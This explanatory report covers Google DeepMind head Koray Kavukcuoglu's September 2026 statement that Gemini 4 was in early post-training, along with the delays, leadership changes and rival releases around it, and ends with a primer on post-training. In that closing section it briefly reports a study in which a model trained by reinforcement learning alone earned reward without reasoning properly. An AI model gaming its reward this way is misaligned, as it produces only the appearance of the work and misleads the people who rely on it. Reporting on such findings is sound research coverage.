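# Koray Kavukcuoglu's September 2026 statement that Gemini 4 was nearly ready

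## Google DeepMind, the Gemini models and Koray Kavukcuoglu

On 23 September 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said that the company's next flagship AI model, Gemini 4, had reached the later stage of its training. Google planned to release an early version as soon as possible and update it quickly afterwards. According to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*, the release was long awaited because Google had fallen behind its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI. Google announced the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and made it available to customers worldwide on 13 October. By 18 November it had released three more versions.

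### The laboratory

Google DeepMind is the division of Google that researches artificial intelligence and builds the company's main AI models. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging two older groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, under Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders. DeepMind started in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities, and Google bought it in 2014. Google Brain was Google's own research team in California. Both worked on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, in which a computer adjusts the connections in a large artificial neural network until the network does well on its training examples. Google ran the two groups side by side for nine years before the merger, and they competed for the same researchers and computers.

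Google then moved product teams into the merged laboratory. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, recounts this from a 2025 talk by Google's Logan Kilpatrick. The team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, moved first, and Google announced that move in October 2024. The teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini developer API followed in 2025. AI Studio is a website for building on Google's models, and the API lets other companies' software send requests to them. The organisation that trains a Gemini model now also runs the chatbot and the developer service through which many outsiders first use it, so a remark about release dates from the head of the laboratory carries more weight than it would have in 2022, when he would have been speaking only for researchers.

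Google DeepMind's work besides Gemini includes video and music generators, a weather forecaster, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and Gemma, a family of open models that anyone can download, according to the laboratory's own directory. Google's products run on Gemini, a family of models that handle text, images, video, audio and computer code together. Older systems needed a separate model for each. The name is Latin for "twins" and refers to Google Brain and DeepMind, as Jeff Dean, for years one of Gemini's technical leaders, explains in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a conversation transcribed by thetranscriptdesk.

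Google uses the name Gemini for both its models and its chatbot. Gemini 4 is a model. The Gemini app runs on such models, as do AI Mode and AI Overviews in Google Search. The app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, so a delay to a new Gemini model affects a very large number of people.

### Version numbers, Pro and Flash

Up to Gemini 3, a model's name had a number and a tier, and it helps to read them separately.

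Gemini 3 came out at the end of 2025, and an upgrade, Gemini 3.1, followed in February 2026. The whole number in a Gemini model's name marks its generation, so Gemini 4 was a bigger step than an upgrade like 3.1.

A model's tier indicates its size, price and speed. Google used the name Pro for its large, most capable models and Flash for its smaller, cheaper, faster ones. Google DeepMind's directory recommends Pro for complex reasoning and Flash for automated work that needs quick responses. Below Flash is Flash-Lite, for very large volumes of simple requests. Deep Think, also in the directory, is a mode of Pro that applies more effort to hard problems in mathematics and science. *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen模型傳聞不斷 官方僅證實Argon與Carbon* (何, 2026) lists routine uses for Flash: classification, extracting information from documents, routing chats, and small steps in longer automated tasks. A company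 might pay for Pro to restructure a large program, but it would have no reason to do so to sort a million customer emails by subject.

By late summer 2026, the Gemini model with the highest version number was a Flash model, so a reader who went by numbers alone would have thought Google's top model much newer than it was. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google launched 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber on 21 July. Erard (2026), in *Google revela nuevas pistas sobre cuándo llega Gemini 4*, notes that the Pro line had received no update since Gemini 3.1 in February, and that Google had missed its own June date for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

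Erard also asked whether Gemini 4 would arrive only as a Flash model or whether the Pro line would finally be updated, which Kavukcuoglu's statement had left open. Google used neither name and instead called the Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists the four that came out by 18 November as Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. They appeared in alphabetical order, possibly by chance. Customers can't tell from the new names which model is bigger, as they could from the old ones. Early in November, when Hydrogen was still a rumour, the press assumed it was the new generation's Flash model, mainly because Argon was priced as a flagship and Google seemed to need something cheaper. Neon, which Faisal places in the middle of the range, replaced both Argon and the old Pro model in the Gemini app, according to *Google lança Gemini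 4 Neon para substituir Argon; veja o que muda* (Fischer, 2026).

### Flagship and frontier

News reports about Gemini 4 use "flagship" and "frontier" almost interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. A flagship model is the most capable general model a company offers under its current version number, while a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. Every company that sells models has a flagship, even if its best model is two years behind. Whether that flagship is also a frontier model depends on what others have released, so its status can change within a week without the company doing anything.

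Gemini 3.1 Pro was still Google's flagship model in the summer of 2026. Kavukcuoglu described Google's models as "a little bit below the frontier" in an interview summarised by TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service. He cited no benchmark, so this was only his impression, though he had good reason to judge the models generously. He also rejected the idea that Google was content to compete on price, saying that nothing mattered except being at the frontier.

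Companies also apply the word to themselves. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), the blog post that announced Argon on 30 September, introduced it as "our frontier model". Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), called it Google's flagship. "Flagship" was a safe enough description that day, since Google had nothing better on general sale. "Frontier" is also a claim about Google's competitors, and outside rankings are a better guide to that than a launch post. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 19 November Neon stood third on a widely used index kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models.

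### The stages of training and release

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. It produces a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but has not yet learned to follow instructions or to act as an agent, carrying out tasks of many steps on its own. Post-training then turns the base model into a usable product, and this is the refinement Kavukcuoglu referred to in September. The Chinese technology site IT之家 said in its report of the statement that post-training makes a model's behaviour more reliable.

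In July, Google called its work on the next generation its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). On 23 September, Kavukcuoglu said Gemini 4 was in the early part of post-training, as IT之家's *谷歌确认新一代旗舰模型Gemini 4即将推出，有望不用等到年底* (2026) reported. Google therefore probably finished the base model in the nine weeks between. That would make the model quite new and explain why he spoke of an early version. Post-training can keep improving a model for months, and a company has to choose when to stop and release it.

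A release can also come in steps. In a limited release, a company gives selected users access to a model before the public. At general availability, any customer can use it. Kitson (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* that Argon went first to trusted defenders against cyberattacks through Google's Fairwind Program. General availability came on 13 October, with a second blog post by Kavukcuoglu, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). How quickly Google kept its word depends on which of the two releases is counted.

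### Kavukcuoglu's career

Kavukcuoglu (Kavukçuoğlu in Turkish spelling) trained as an aerospace engineer in Ankara before turning to computer science. He received his doctorate from New York University in 2010 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, when most researchers in the field thought little of the method. After working at the research laboratory of the electronics company NEC, he joined DeepMind in 2012, when it was a small startup with no products, and founded its deep learning team.

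Google usually mentions two pieces of his research when introducing him. Deep Q-Network, or DQN, was a program that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error, using only the pixels on the screen and the score. WaveNet was a neural network that produced speech one tiny slice of sound at a time. Its speech sounded far more natural than that of earlier systems that joined recorded fragments. Kavukcuoglu is listed second on the DQN papers and last on the WaveNet paper, a position that often goes to the senior researcher.

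Kavukcuoglu rose to chief technology officer of Google DeepMind. In June 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, also made him Google's first Chief AI Architect. Pichai created the post to get the laboratory's models into Google's products faster, and Kavukcuoglu moved from London to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, for the job. He stayed on as chief technology officer, working on both research and products, and took charge of the laboratory a year later.

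### The change of 5 August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis announced the handover to staff on 5 August 2026, and Google published both messages that day in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai. Hassabis had been the laboratory's chief executive, but neither message gives Kavukcuoglu that title. Kavukcuoglu kept the title of Chief AI Architect, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* confirmed.

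According to Pichai's message, the new head oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with developers. This put nearly every step of Gemini 4, from training to release, under one person. When he said seven weeks later that an early version would come soon, the decision to release it was largely his, though he answered to Pichai and Google has its own safety rules for new models.

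Explaining the change, Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close at hand and that he wanted time for the big picture. Pichai wrote that the two of them had long been discussing such a role. A day later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that there were two competing explanations for why Hassabis had really stepped back. Messages like Hassabis's and Pichai's are written to reassure employees, and they are much better evidence of who got which job than of why. The timing was also awkward because several senior researchers, including Dean, were leaving to found their own company.

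Pichai's examples of the laboratory's momentum were demand for Flash, the new cybersecurity model and downloads of Gemma, but no Pro model. He added that Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve", without naming any, and wrote about upcoming releases only in general terms.

Hassabis was more specific. He wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while", and that he was excited about the progress of the new models, "including Gemini 4". Google had already used that name publicly in July, but his statement shows that Kavukcuoglu took over a model already in development, one he had been responsible for in his earlier posts. Kavukcuoglu said little in public about its progress until 23 September, when Jessica Lessin, the founder of The Information, interviewed him at the publication's AI Agenda Live conference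 in San Francisco. The Information titled the interview *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

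## What Kavukcuoglu said on 23 September 2026

AI Agenda Live was an event for people who follow the AI business closely. According to Palazzolo's *What I Learned From AI Agenda Live*, the other speakers included leaders of OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Blackstone and the software companies Replit and Atlassian. Lessin's session with Kavukcuoglu covered how Google was carrying out its AI strategy and when autonomous systems would arrive, according to The Information's page for the video. News coverage of the session focused on his remarks about Gemini 4.

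Kavukcuoglu spoke in the same week that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which followed recent new versions of its Mythos and Fable models, as Erard recounts. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the smaller siblings of its most capable model, Astra. Google had said very little publicly about its own next flagship, and nothing that showed outsiders how far along it was. In July it had given the model's name and mentioned the pre-training run, and Pichai had told analysts on Alphabet's earnings call that he was "excited by the progress we are seeing at the frontier", as 9to5Google reported.

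The Information sells its journalism by subscription, so many people read about the interview in other outlets. IT之家 published one of the fullest accounts on 24 September, with several of Kavukcuoglu's answers translated into Chinese. A translation keeps the sense of his answers but not his exact English, which matters because the meaning of such short remarks depends heavily on individual words.

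### His claims about Gemini 4

Kavukcuoglu's most informative remark was that Gemini 4 had reached post-training and was in the early part of it. The work of making it reliable enough to sell had therefore only recently begun. 金融界's *谷歌DeepMind负责人称Gemini4即将发布* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, reports the same stage. The item carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, so it hardly counts as separate confirmation.

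He hoped to release the model "well before the end of the year". IT之家 and Erard both put that phrase in quotation marks, in Chinese and Spanish, so it was probably his own and not a journalist's paraphrase. The year had fourteen weeks left, and few people would describe a launch just before Christmas as "well before" its end, so he was in effect suggesting October or November.

According to IT之家, Kavukcuoglu said that Google intended to release the early results of post-training as soon as possible, because it had seen the results and was excited. The word for "results" is easy to misread in translation. It refers first to the model itself, an early version with only part of its post-training done, which is how Erard describes it, and then to how well the model was doing, which had excited people inside Google. 观点新媒体's *谷歌拟年底前推出Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese business report, refers to internal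 test results and adds that Google did not want to wait until it had finished all its optimisation and then release everything at once.

Nobody outside Google could check how encouraging those results were, and the head of any laboratory would be expected to speak well of its next model. The decision to release early is slightly better evidence, since a poor first version would have embarrassed a company that already had a reputation for being behind. But being behind is also a reason to release early whatever the results. Qué!'s *Gemini 4 de Google DeepMind ya está casi listo* (2026), a Spanish report, attributed the hurry to OpenAI. Confidence in the model and pressure to catch up could easily both have been motives, and nothing in his reported answers distinguishes between them.

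The plan was a change from Google's approach to Gemini 3.5 Pro. In July, 9to5Google reported that Google was testing that model with partners and would launch it "as soon as it's ready", which set no deadline. Two months later, Google still had not launched it. With Gemini 4, Google meant to release a version it knew was unfinished. There was still reason for caution about Gemini 4's timing, because Gemini 3.5 Pro had also seemed very close to release when partners were testing it.

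Kavukcuoglu said quick updates would follow the first version. That made an early release easier to justify, because customers would not have to tolerate its faults for long. Almost any schedule of updates could have met this promise as IT之家 and Erard report it. They do not say how often updates would come, how many there would be, or whether an update would be an improved copy of the same model or a new model with its own name.

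Google hoped to release the model as soon as possible, but on 23 September it was still developing safeguards and running safety tests. IT之家 reports the safety work without attributing the information to Kavukcuoglu, so it may have come from someone else at Google or from a journalist's own reporting.

Google's engineers were already using Gemini 4 in Antigravity, the company's coding tool, in which an AI model works as a programming agent. Erard attributes this to Kavukcuoglu directly. This is the best evidence in the statement that the model was close to being usable, because it concerns what people were doing with the model rather than what someone hoped or felt about it. A model that lost track of its instructions halfway through a task would have been little use in such a tool. But a company's own engineers will put up with faults that a paying customer would not, and neither account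 gives the number of engineers who used it or how much of their work it did. The safety tests were also still going on while they used it.

### His answers on Google's position and on AGI

When asked whether he worried that Google had fallen behind, Kavukcuoglu said he had complete confidence in his team, which he called incredibly strong, and was certain Google would always be at the frontier. An analyst had asked Pichai much the same question on the July earnings call, about how confident he was that the Gemini models could stay at the frontier.

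Kavukcuoglu responded to doubts about the products Google was selling at the time by talking about people and the future. 观点新媒体, drawing on The Information, reported that Google's existing models had fallen behind the latest flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI in complex reasoning. IT之家's account does not show him disputing this, and he more or less conceded it when he said, according to TechFeed's summary, that Google's models were slightly below the frontier. He did not say whether Google had formally cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, only that the priority was now to release Gemini 4.

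Kavukcuoglu took no position on whether the industry had reached AGI. He thought this was the wrong discussion and that people should ask whether they can build trustworthy agents. IT之家 contrasts this with others in the industry who have a position. His emphasis also differed from that of Hassabis's message to staff seven weeks earlier, which described AGI as close.

There is a good case for preferring his question. People disagree about what AGI means, so two of them can give opposite answers about the same model without either being wrong. A company deciding whether to let an agent change its software does not need to settle what AGI means, but it does need to decide whether to trust the agent. Trust also needs a definition. An agent might deserve trust because it rarely makes mistakes, or because it does not act against the wishes of the people it works for, and a model could do well on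 one and badly on the other. IT之家's account does not include a definition of trust or a way to measure it. The answer was also convenient for the head of a laboratory that was behind, since it moved the conversation away from who was ahead.

### What he left out

Kavukcuoglu gave no release date. Golberg (2026), in *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu*, pointed out that Google had not disclosed the model's performance or terms of access either, so it was unclear whether he meant a limited release or general availability. IT之家 and Erard also report no price or benchmark scores, which companies usually publish with a new model. A business choosing between models that week could compare Claude Opus 5.5 with what it already had, but could not judge whether Gemini 4 was worth waiting for.

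Erard found the release window much too vague, but reasoned that the model could be ready in a few weeks because post-training was already under way. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon a week after the interview.

### How the press worded it

Within days, news outlets were reporting the same few remarks differently. The Information's summary said Google was "nearing the release" of the model. Qué! called the model almost ready in its headline and said in the summary that it was in a refinement phase. Webtekno's Turkish report, *Google'ın Türk Yapay Zekâ Liderinden Açıklama Geldi*, went further and said Kavukcuoglu himself had announced that the model was almost ready. Kurfürst (2026) wrote in the Czech article *Google dokončuje Gemini 4. Nový šéf DeepMindu slibuje vydání co nejdříve* that the model was in the final phase of development.

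The table gives the wordings in English translation.

| Report | Language | State of the model | Expected release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT之家 | Chinese | Early post-training | Far earlier than the end of the year |
| 金融界 | Chinese | Early post-training | Far earlier than the end of the year |
| 观点新媒体 | Chinese | Early post-training | Before the end of the year |
| Erard | Spanish | Post-training | Well before the end of the year; later in the article, before December |
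| Qué! | Spanish | Refinement phase; almost ready | Well before the end of the year |
| Golberg | French | Post-training | Well before the end of 2026; in the headline, much earlier than planned |
| Kurfürst | Czech | Final phase of development | Much earlier than the end of the year |
| Webtekno | Turkish | Almost ready | Very soon |

"Early post-training" and "final phase" can both be accurate, since post-training is the last big stage of training. But someone who read only Kurfürst's phrase would think Google had nearly finished, when Kavukcuoglu had described work that was just beginning. "Refinement" is a fair everyday word for post-training, but it doesn't indicate how much work remained.

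Kavukcuoglu's reported words best support the reading that Gemini 4 was early in the last stage of its training, and that a first version was close because Google had decided not to wait for that stage to end. "Almost ready" is wrong as a description of the training but reasonable as a description of the release, given that plan and the fact that engineers were already working with the model. IT之家, which quotes Kavukcuoglu at some length, does not attribute the phrase to him.

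观点新媒体 differs from most of the other reports on timing. Its wording would allow a release as late as 31 December, while most of the others, across four languages, say "well before the end of the year" or something equivalent. The reports are not independent, since Erard and 观点新媒体 both cite The Information and others may well have drawn on it too. Together, they are worth little more than a single report as evidence that Google would release the model quickly. They are better evidence of what Kavukcuoglu said. "Well before" is the safer version of his remark, because several people translating the same English words are unlikely to have strengthened them in the same way by accident.

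Golberg's headline claim that Gemini 4 is coming earlier than planned goes beyond Kavukcuoglu's reported words. IT之家 and Erard mention no previous date for Gemini 4. They do mention June for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and by that standard Google's next big model was late. Golberg wrote more carefully in the article's summary that Gemini 4 could arrive well before December.

The reports also differed on whether Kavukcuoglu had made a promise. IT之家 and 金融界 reported that he hoped to release the model well before the end of the year, while Erard wrote that he had promised to. Kurfürst's headline likewise described a promise to release it as soon as possible, which IT之家 reported as an intention. For the date, a hope is more believable than a promise, because Google had missed its last one and was still running safety tests on the new model.

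## Why Google had gone ten months without a new flagship

Google was in a much better position when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, ten months before Kavukcuoglu's interview. Even *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), a scathing assessment from the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls Gemini 3 Pro arguably the best model in the world at that point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the release by declaring a "code red", an internal emergency.

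### How Gemini 3.5 Pro slipped

Google followed the 3.1 upgrade of February 2026 with the 3.5 series, which Pichai presented on 19 May at I/O, the company's yearly developer conference. He launched 3.5 Flash that day and said that 3.5 Pro, which Google was already using internally, "will be coming next month" (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*).

Google did not release 3.5 Pro in June, and on 16 July Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule. According to PYMNTS's summary of that report, *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026), many people had expected 3.5 Pro at the May conference, and Google was still trying to improve it, especially at writing code. Google also missed a mid-July date, according to Nolan's Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), which draws on interviews with three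 current employees and one former employee of the laboratory.

Partners were testing the model on 21 July, and a spokesperson told Fortune in August that it was still in testing. A week after Kavukcuoglu's interview, Mills (2026) wrote in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that the June model "never came out".

It is less clear whether Google cancelled 3.5 Pro. Kan and colleagues wrote on 7 August that Google had "silently canceled" the model, but they gave no source, and Fortune published the spokesperson's statement three days later. Kavukcuoglu did not settle the matter in September. The answer made little difference to customers, who had no model either way, but it matters more for judging whether Google's statements can be trusted. If the claim is right, the company was describing a model as "in testing" after it had given up on releasing it.

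### Whether 3.1 counts as a new flagship

IT之家 counts ten months because it is counting generations, starting from Gemini 3, and it calls Gemini 4 the first next-generation flagship since then. One could reasonably count seven months instead, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than the model it replaced and became Google's flagship in February. Ten seems fairer, because Google itself numbered 3.1 as an upgrade, and OpenAI and Anthropic did more in those months than upgrade the models they had in November.

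Pichai said in May that 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Nolan reports that by August Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, regarded 3.6 Flash as the strongest model Google had shipped. So for part of the summer, Google's best-scoring model was one it had designed to be small and cheap. IT之家 nevertheless describes the Flash models as weaker at complex reasoning. These accounts are compatible, because a model can have a higher average across many benchmarks and still fail the hardest problems. But it is odd for a flagship to score below a smaller model, and this suggests that 3.1 Pro had become the flagship mainly by default.

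### The Flash models and Kavukcuoglu's explanation

Google did keep releasing models. In May, Pichai described 3.5 Flash as four times as fast as other frontier models and less than half the price of comparable ones. Its successor, 3.6 Flash, came out on 21 July and used up to 17% fewer output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates and customers pay for, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash after 3.6 Flash.

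Pichai said on the July earnings call that Google was aiming to release models almost monthly. 9to5Google connects this remark with the Flash line. Google had been slower until then, with nine weeks between 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. The laboratory's list gives no dates for 3.7 and 3.8, but two more models in the ten weeks before Gemini 4 would be close to the target. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap* noted at the time that 3.5 Pro did not seem to be part of the monthly plan.

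In the September interview, Kavukcuoglu presented the focus on Flash as a choice. He said that after Gemini 3 and 3.1, Google took a small step back from 3.5 Pro and put its effort into the Flash models, because learning as fast as possible mattered most. This reasoning makes sense, since a small model takes less time and computing power to train than a large one. A team can try a new method, release the result to users and find its problems while a large model would still be in training.

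He had described something similar in May, before the delay. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported from a panel at I/O that the main aim of 3.5 Flash was to make coding and agentic work much better, and that Google's staff had used it intensively and passed the problems they found to its researchers. Pichai said Google's internal developer tools were processing half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than three trillion by May.

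The timing suggests that Google's wish to learn faster was not the original reason for the delay. Pichai is unlikely to have promised 3.5 Pro for June if Google had already decided in the spring to step back from it, and if Google decided after that, the model was already late. Google probably tried to finish 3.5 Pro, found that it wasn't good enough, and stopped treating it as the priority at some point in the summer. If so, Kavukcuoglu's account fairly describes the later decision but leaves out what led to it.

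### Agentic coding

The best-supported explanation for the original delay is that Google's models were weak at agentic coding, where a model has to read existing files, make changes, run tests and correct its own mistakes. On the July call, Pichai named coding and agentic coding as an example of where Google needed to improve. He was answering what The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (2026) calls a run of pointed questions from analysts, and he added that Google was still at the frontier in many other respects.

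Google engineers traced the problem back about a year. Three told Nolan it had caused the delays, and one said that in the summer of 2025 Google was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with OpenAI on chat while its rivals were working on agents. An employee who had worked on training the models gave a similar account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). These accounts are anonymous and may come from some of the same people. Hill-Smith independently judged that Google's models lagged significantly on tests of coding agents.

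The mistake was serious because a good coding agent turned out to be useful for much more than code. Anthropic used the technology behind Claude Code, its programming agent, to build Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents for people who don't program.

Bloomberg also found organisational causes. Many layers of people at Google had a say in preparing a model for release, and rival internal groups were each building their own AI coding tools. These problems would slow down any model, though they apparently did not stop Google from releasing the Flash models.

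Mediocre coding alone doesn't explain why Google didn't release 3.5 Pro, since a company can still release such a model. Kan and colleagues, citing industry chatter, suggest a possible reason, which is that the model was roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Google had been comparing 3.5 Flash with the newer Opus 4.7 in May, so releasing a large, expensive model at the older level would have been embarrassing. This is rumour from a firm with a very low opinion of Gemini, but it fits with what Google admitted.

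### Computing power

A second explanation is that Google moved its computing power to Gemini 4. Pichai more or less said so on the July call. He wanted Google to compete at the frontier as it stood when Gemini 4 came out, and said the company was "applying a lot of our compute and effort in that direction", according to 9to5Google. He also said the next generation needed "much larger base models". If he is right, further work on 3.5 Pro might never have brought it level with its rivals.

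Google had to choose because it did not have enough chips for everything. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) called the company "supply constrained". But when he spoke, Gemini 4's pre-training had only just begun, and 3.5 Pro had already missed its June date. The shift to Gemini 4 therefore doesn't explain the delay well, though it is a good explanation of why 3.5 Pro never appeared.

Kan and colleagues think the computing power went instead to customers of Google Cloud, the division that rents out computers. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Kan and colleagues estimate that it is selling more than a fifth of its TPU shipments between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic. Anthropic rents hundreds of thousands more. Asked about this on the call, Pichai said Google's first priority in allocating TPUs was to compete at the frontier.

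The estimate mostly concerns chips that Google had yet to deliver, so it is weak evidence about a model that was due in June. SemiAnalysis does make a good point about incentives, because Google was making a great deal of money from a competitor's success. Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82% in a year, to $24.8 billion in the quarter, and Alphabet owned about 14% of Anthropic, which produced around $80 billion of unrealised gains in the same quarter as the stake rose in value, according to The Next Web. Kan and colleagues also put Gemini's chances of ever regaining the lead at zero, which was very confident given that they had not seen Google's next model.

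Hill-Smith drew a milder conclusion from the same business, arguing that having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google can do well with a slightly worse one because it also has the chips, the cloud and the products. This may help explain why Google let the gap between flagships continue. Alphabet's shares fell roughly 9% between late April and the July call, which The Next Web attributes to the delays and the loss of senior staff.

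### The departures

In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of the technical leaders of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. On 5 August, the day of the leadership change, Jeff Dean left to found a company called Discovery Loop. Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's leaders, went with him, as did Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, two of Google's most senior engineers. According to Kan and colleagues, Kavukcuoglu was the only Gemini co-lead who remained.

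Most of these departures came too late to explain the missing flagship. Dean and Vinyals left after 3.5 Pro had missed both its June and July dates. Shazeer left in the month the model was due, when most of the work on it should have been over. Kan and colleagues also report that many people had left the reinforcement learning teams, which train models through trial and error and reward, but they do not say how many left or exactly when. Those losses could have done more direct damage, because companies use reinforcement learning to teach models to code and act as agents.

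There is also some evidence that the delay caused departures, as well as departures causing the delay. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) in late August that people were leaving partly out of frustration at Google's place in the AI race. They also cited large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports a different reason from Dean, who said he would have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company.

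Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios in July that low morale was contributing to the late releases. Some linked it to Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use its models, others to exhaustion from always being a step behind. One engineer described 60-hour weeks to Nolan. Google denied that morale was holding back its models. It said that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted. Those figures are evidence against a mass exodus, but they don't resolve the worry about Gemini's leaders, since a company can lose several of its most important researchers even as overall departures fall.

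### What OpenAI and Anthropic released meanwhile

The ten-month gap mattered more because the field was moving quickly. The table lists Google's newest Pro model alongside the models its rivals had released by three dates in 2026. The May entries come from the comparison Pichai showed at I/O, and the July entries come from a note SemiAnalysis sent its clients on July 9.

| By | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
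|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 9 July | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Late September | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Version numbers are not comparable across companies, so the table shows the pace of releases, not the quality of the models. Outside rankings are a better guide to quality, and they also showed Google falling behind. Fortune (2026) reported in June that 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro often ranked outside the top five on leaderboards, behind some Chinese models as well as American ones. By August, Hill-Smith's index put Google's best model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

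The contrast was sharpest in the last ten days of September. Schenck (2026) recounts in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed Opus 5.5 within days. GPT-6.1 Sol was an update to a model that OpenAI had only just released. But Mills reports that OpenAI had recently decided to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, the update to its most capable model, because of security problems.

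## How a trained model is refined before release

When Kavukcuoglu spoke on 23 September, Google had a base model for Gemini 4 and was turning it into a product. A base model only continues text. If someone types "How do I reverse a list in Python?", it may answer, but it may just as well add more beginner's questions, because web pages with one such question often contain others. Post-training makes the model likely to answer, and then, with much more work, likely to answer correctly.

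Google publishes little about how it refines a trained model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, a short public description of the model and its testing, lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data, but doesn't explain how Google combined them. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google adds tool-use data to the list but declines to give more detail, saying that doing so could create security weaknesses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about one of its more than ninety pages to model training. The steps below therefore come from public research. Google very likely uses some version of each, since it names the methods and data involved, but it combines them in its own way.

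### Learning from examples

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Engineers pair prompts with good responses and train the base model to predict each response one token at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 0.11 if it was 90%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. Pre-training works the same way but uses a much larger and messier collection of text, so it takes much longer than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still greatly changes the format and manner of a model's output.

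A model trained only to imitate error-free solutions gets no practice at detecting mistakes partway through its own work, and a coding agent badly needs that practice.

The best-known public recipe is the one for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises it. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned it again on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others covering writing, role-play and other general tasks. For the second round of fine-tuning, it used rejection sampling, which means generating many responses and keeping only the good ones. The steps can thus repeat, and a partly trained model can produce examples for its own next stage.

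DeepSeek also explored training by reinforcement learning alone, without the examples. Others have had less success with this approach. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. With reinforcement learning alone, the model consistently earned reward without reasoning properly and left its reasoning unfinished. The researchers then tried fine-tuning it on a small set of reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. The task may partly explain the difficulty, because a guess between two options is right half the time, so a correct answer is poor evidence of good reasoning. A long mathematics problem is much harder to get right by luck.

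### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, each receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of reasoning in chess, describes several sources for the score. Software can check a result, for example by running a program's tests. People can judge responses, a separate reward model can learn to predict their judgements, or a general language model can act as the judge.

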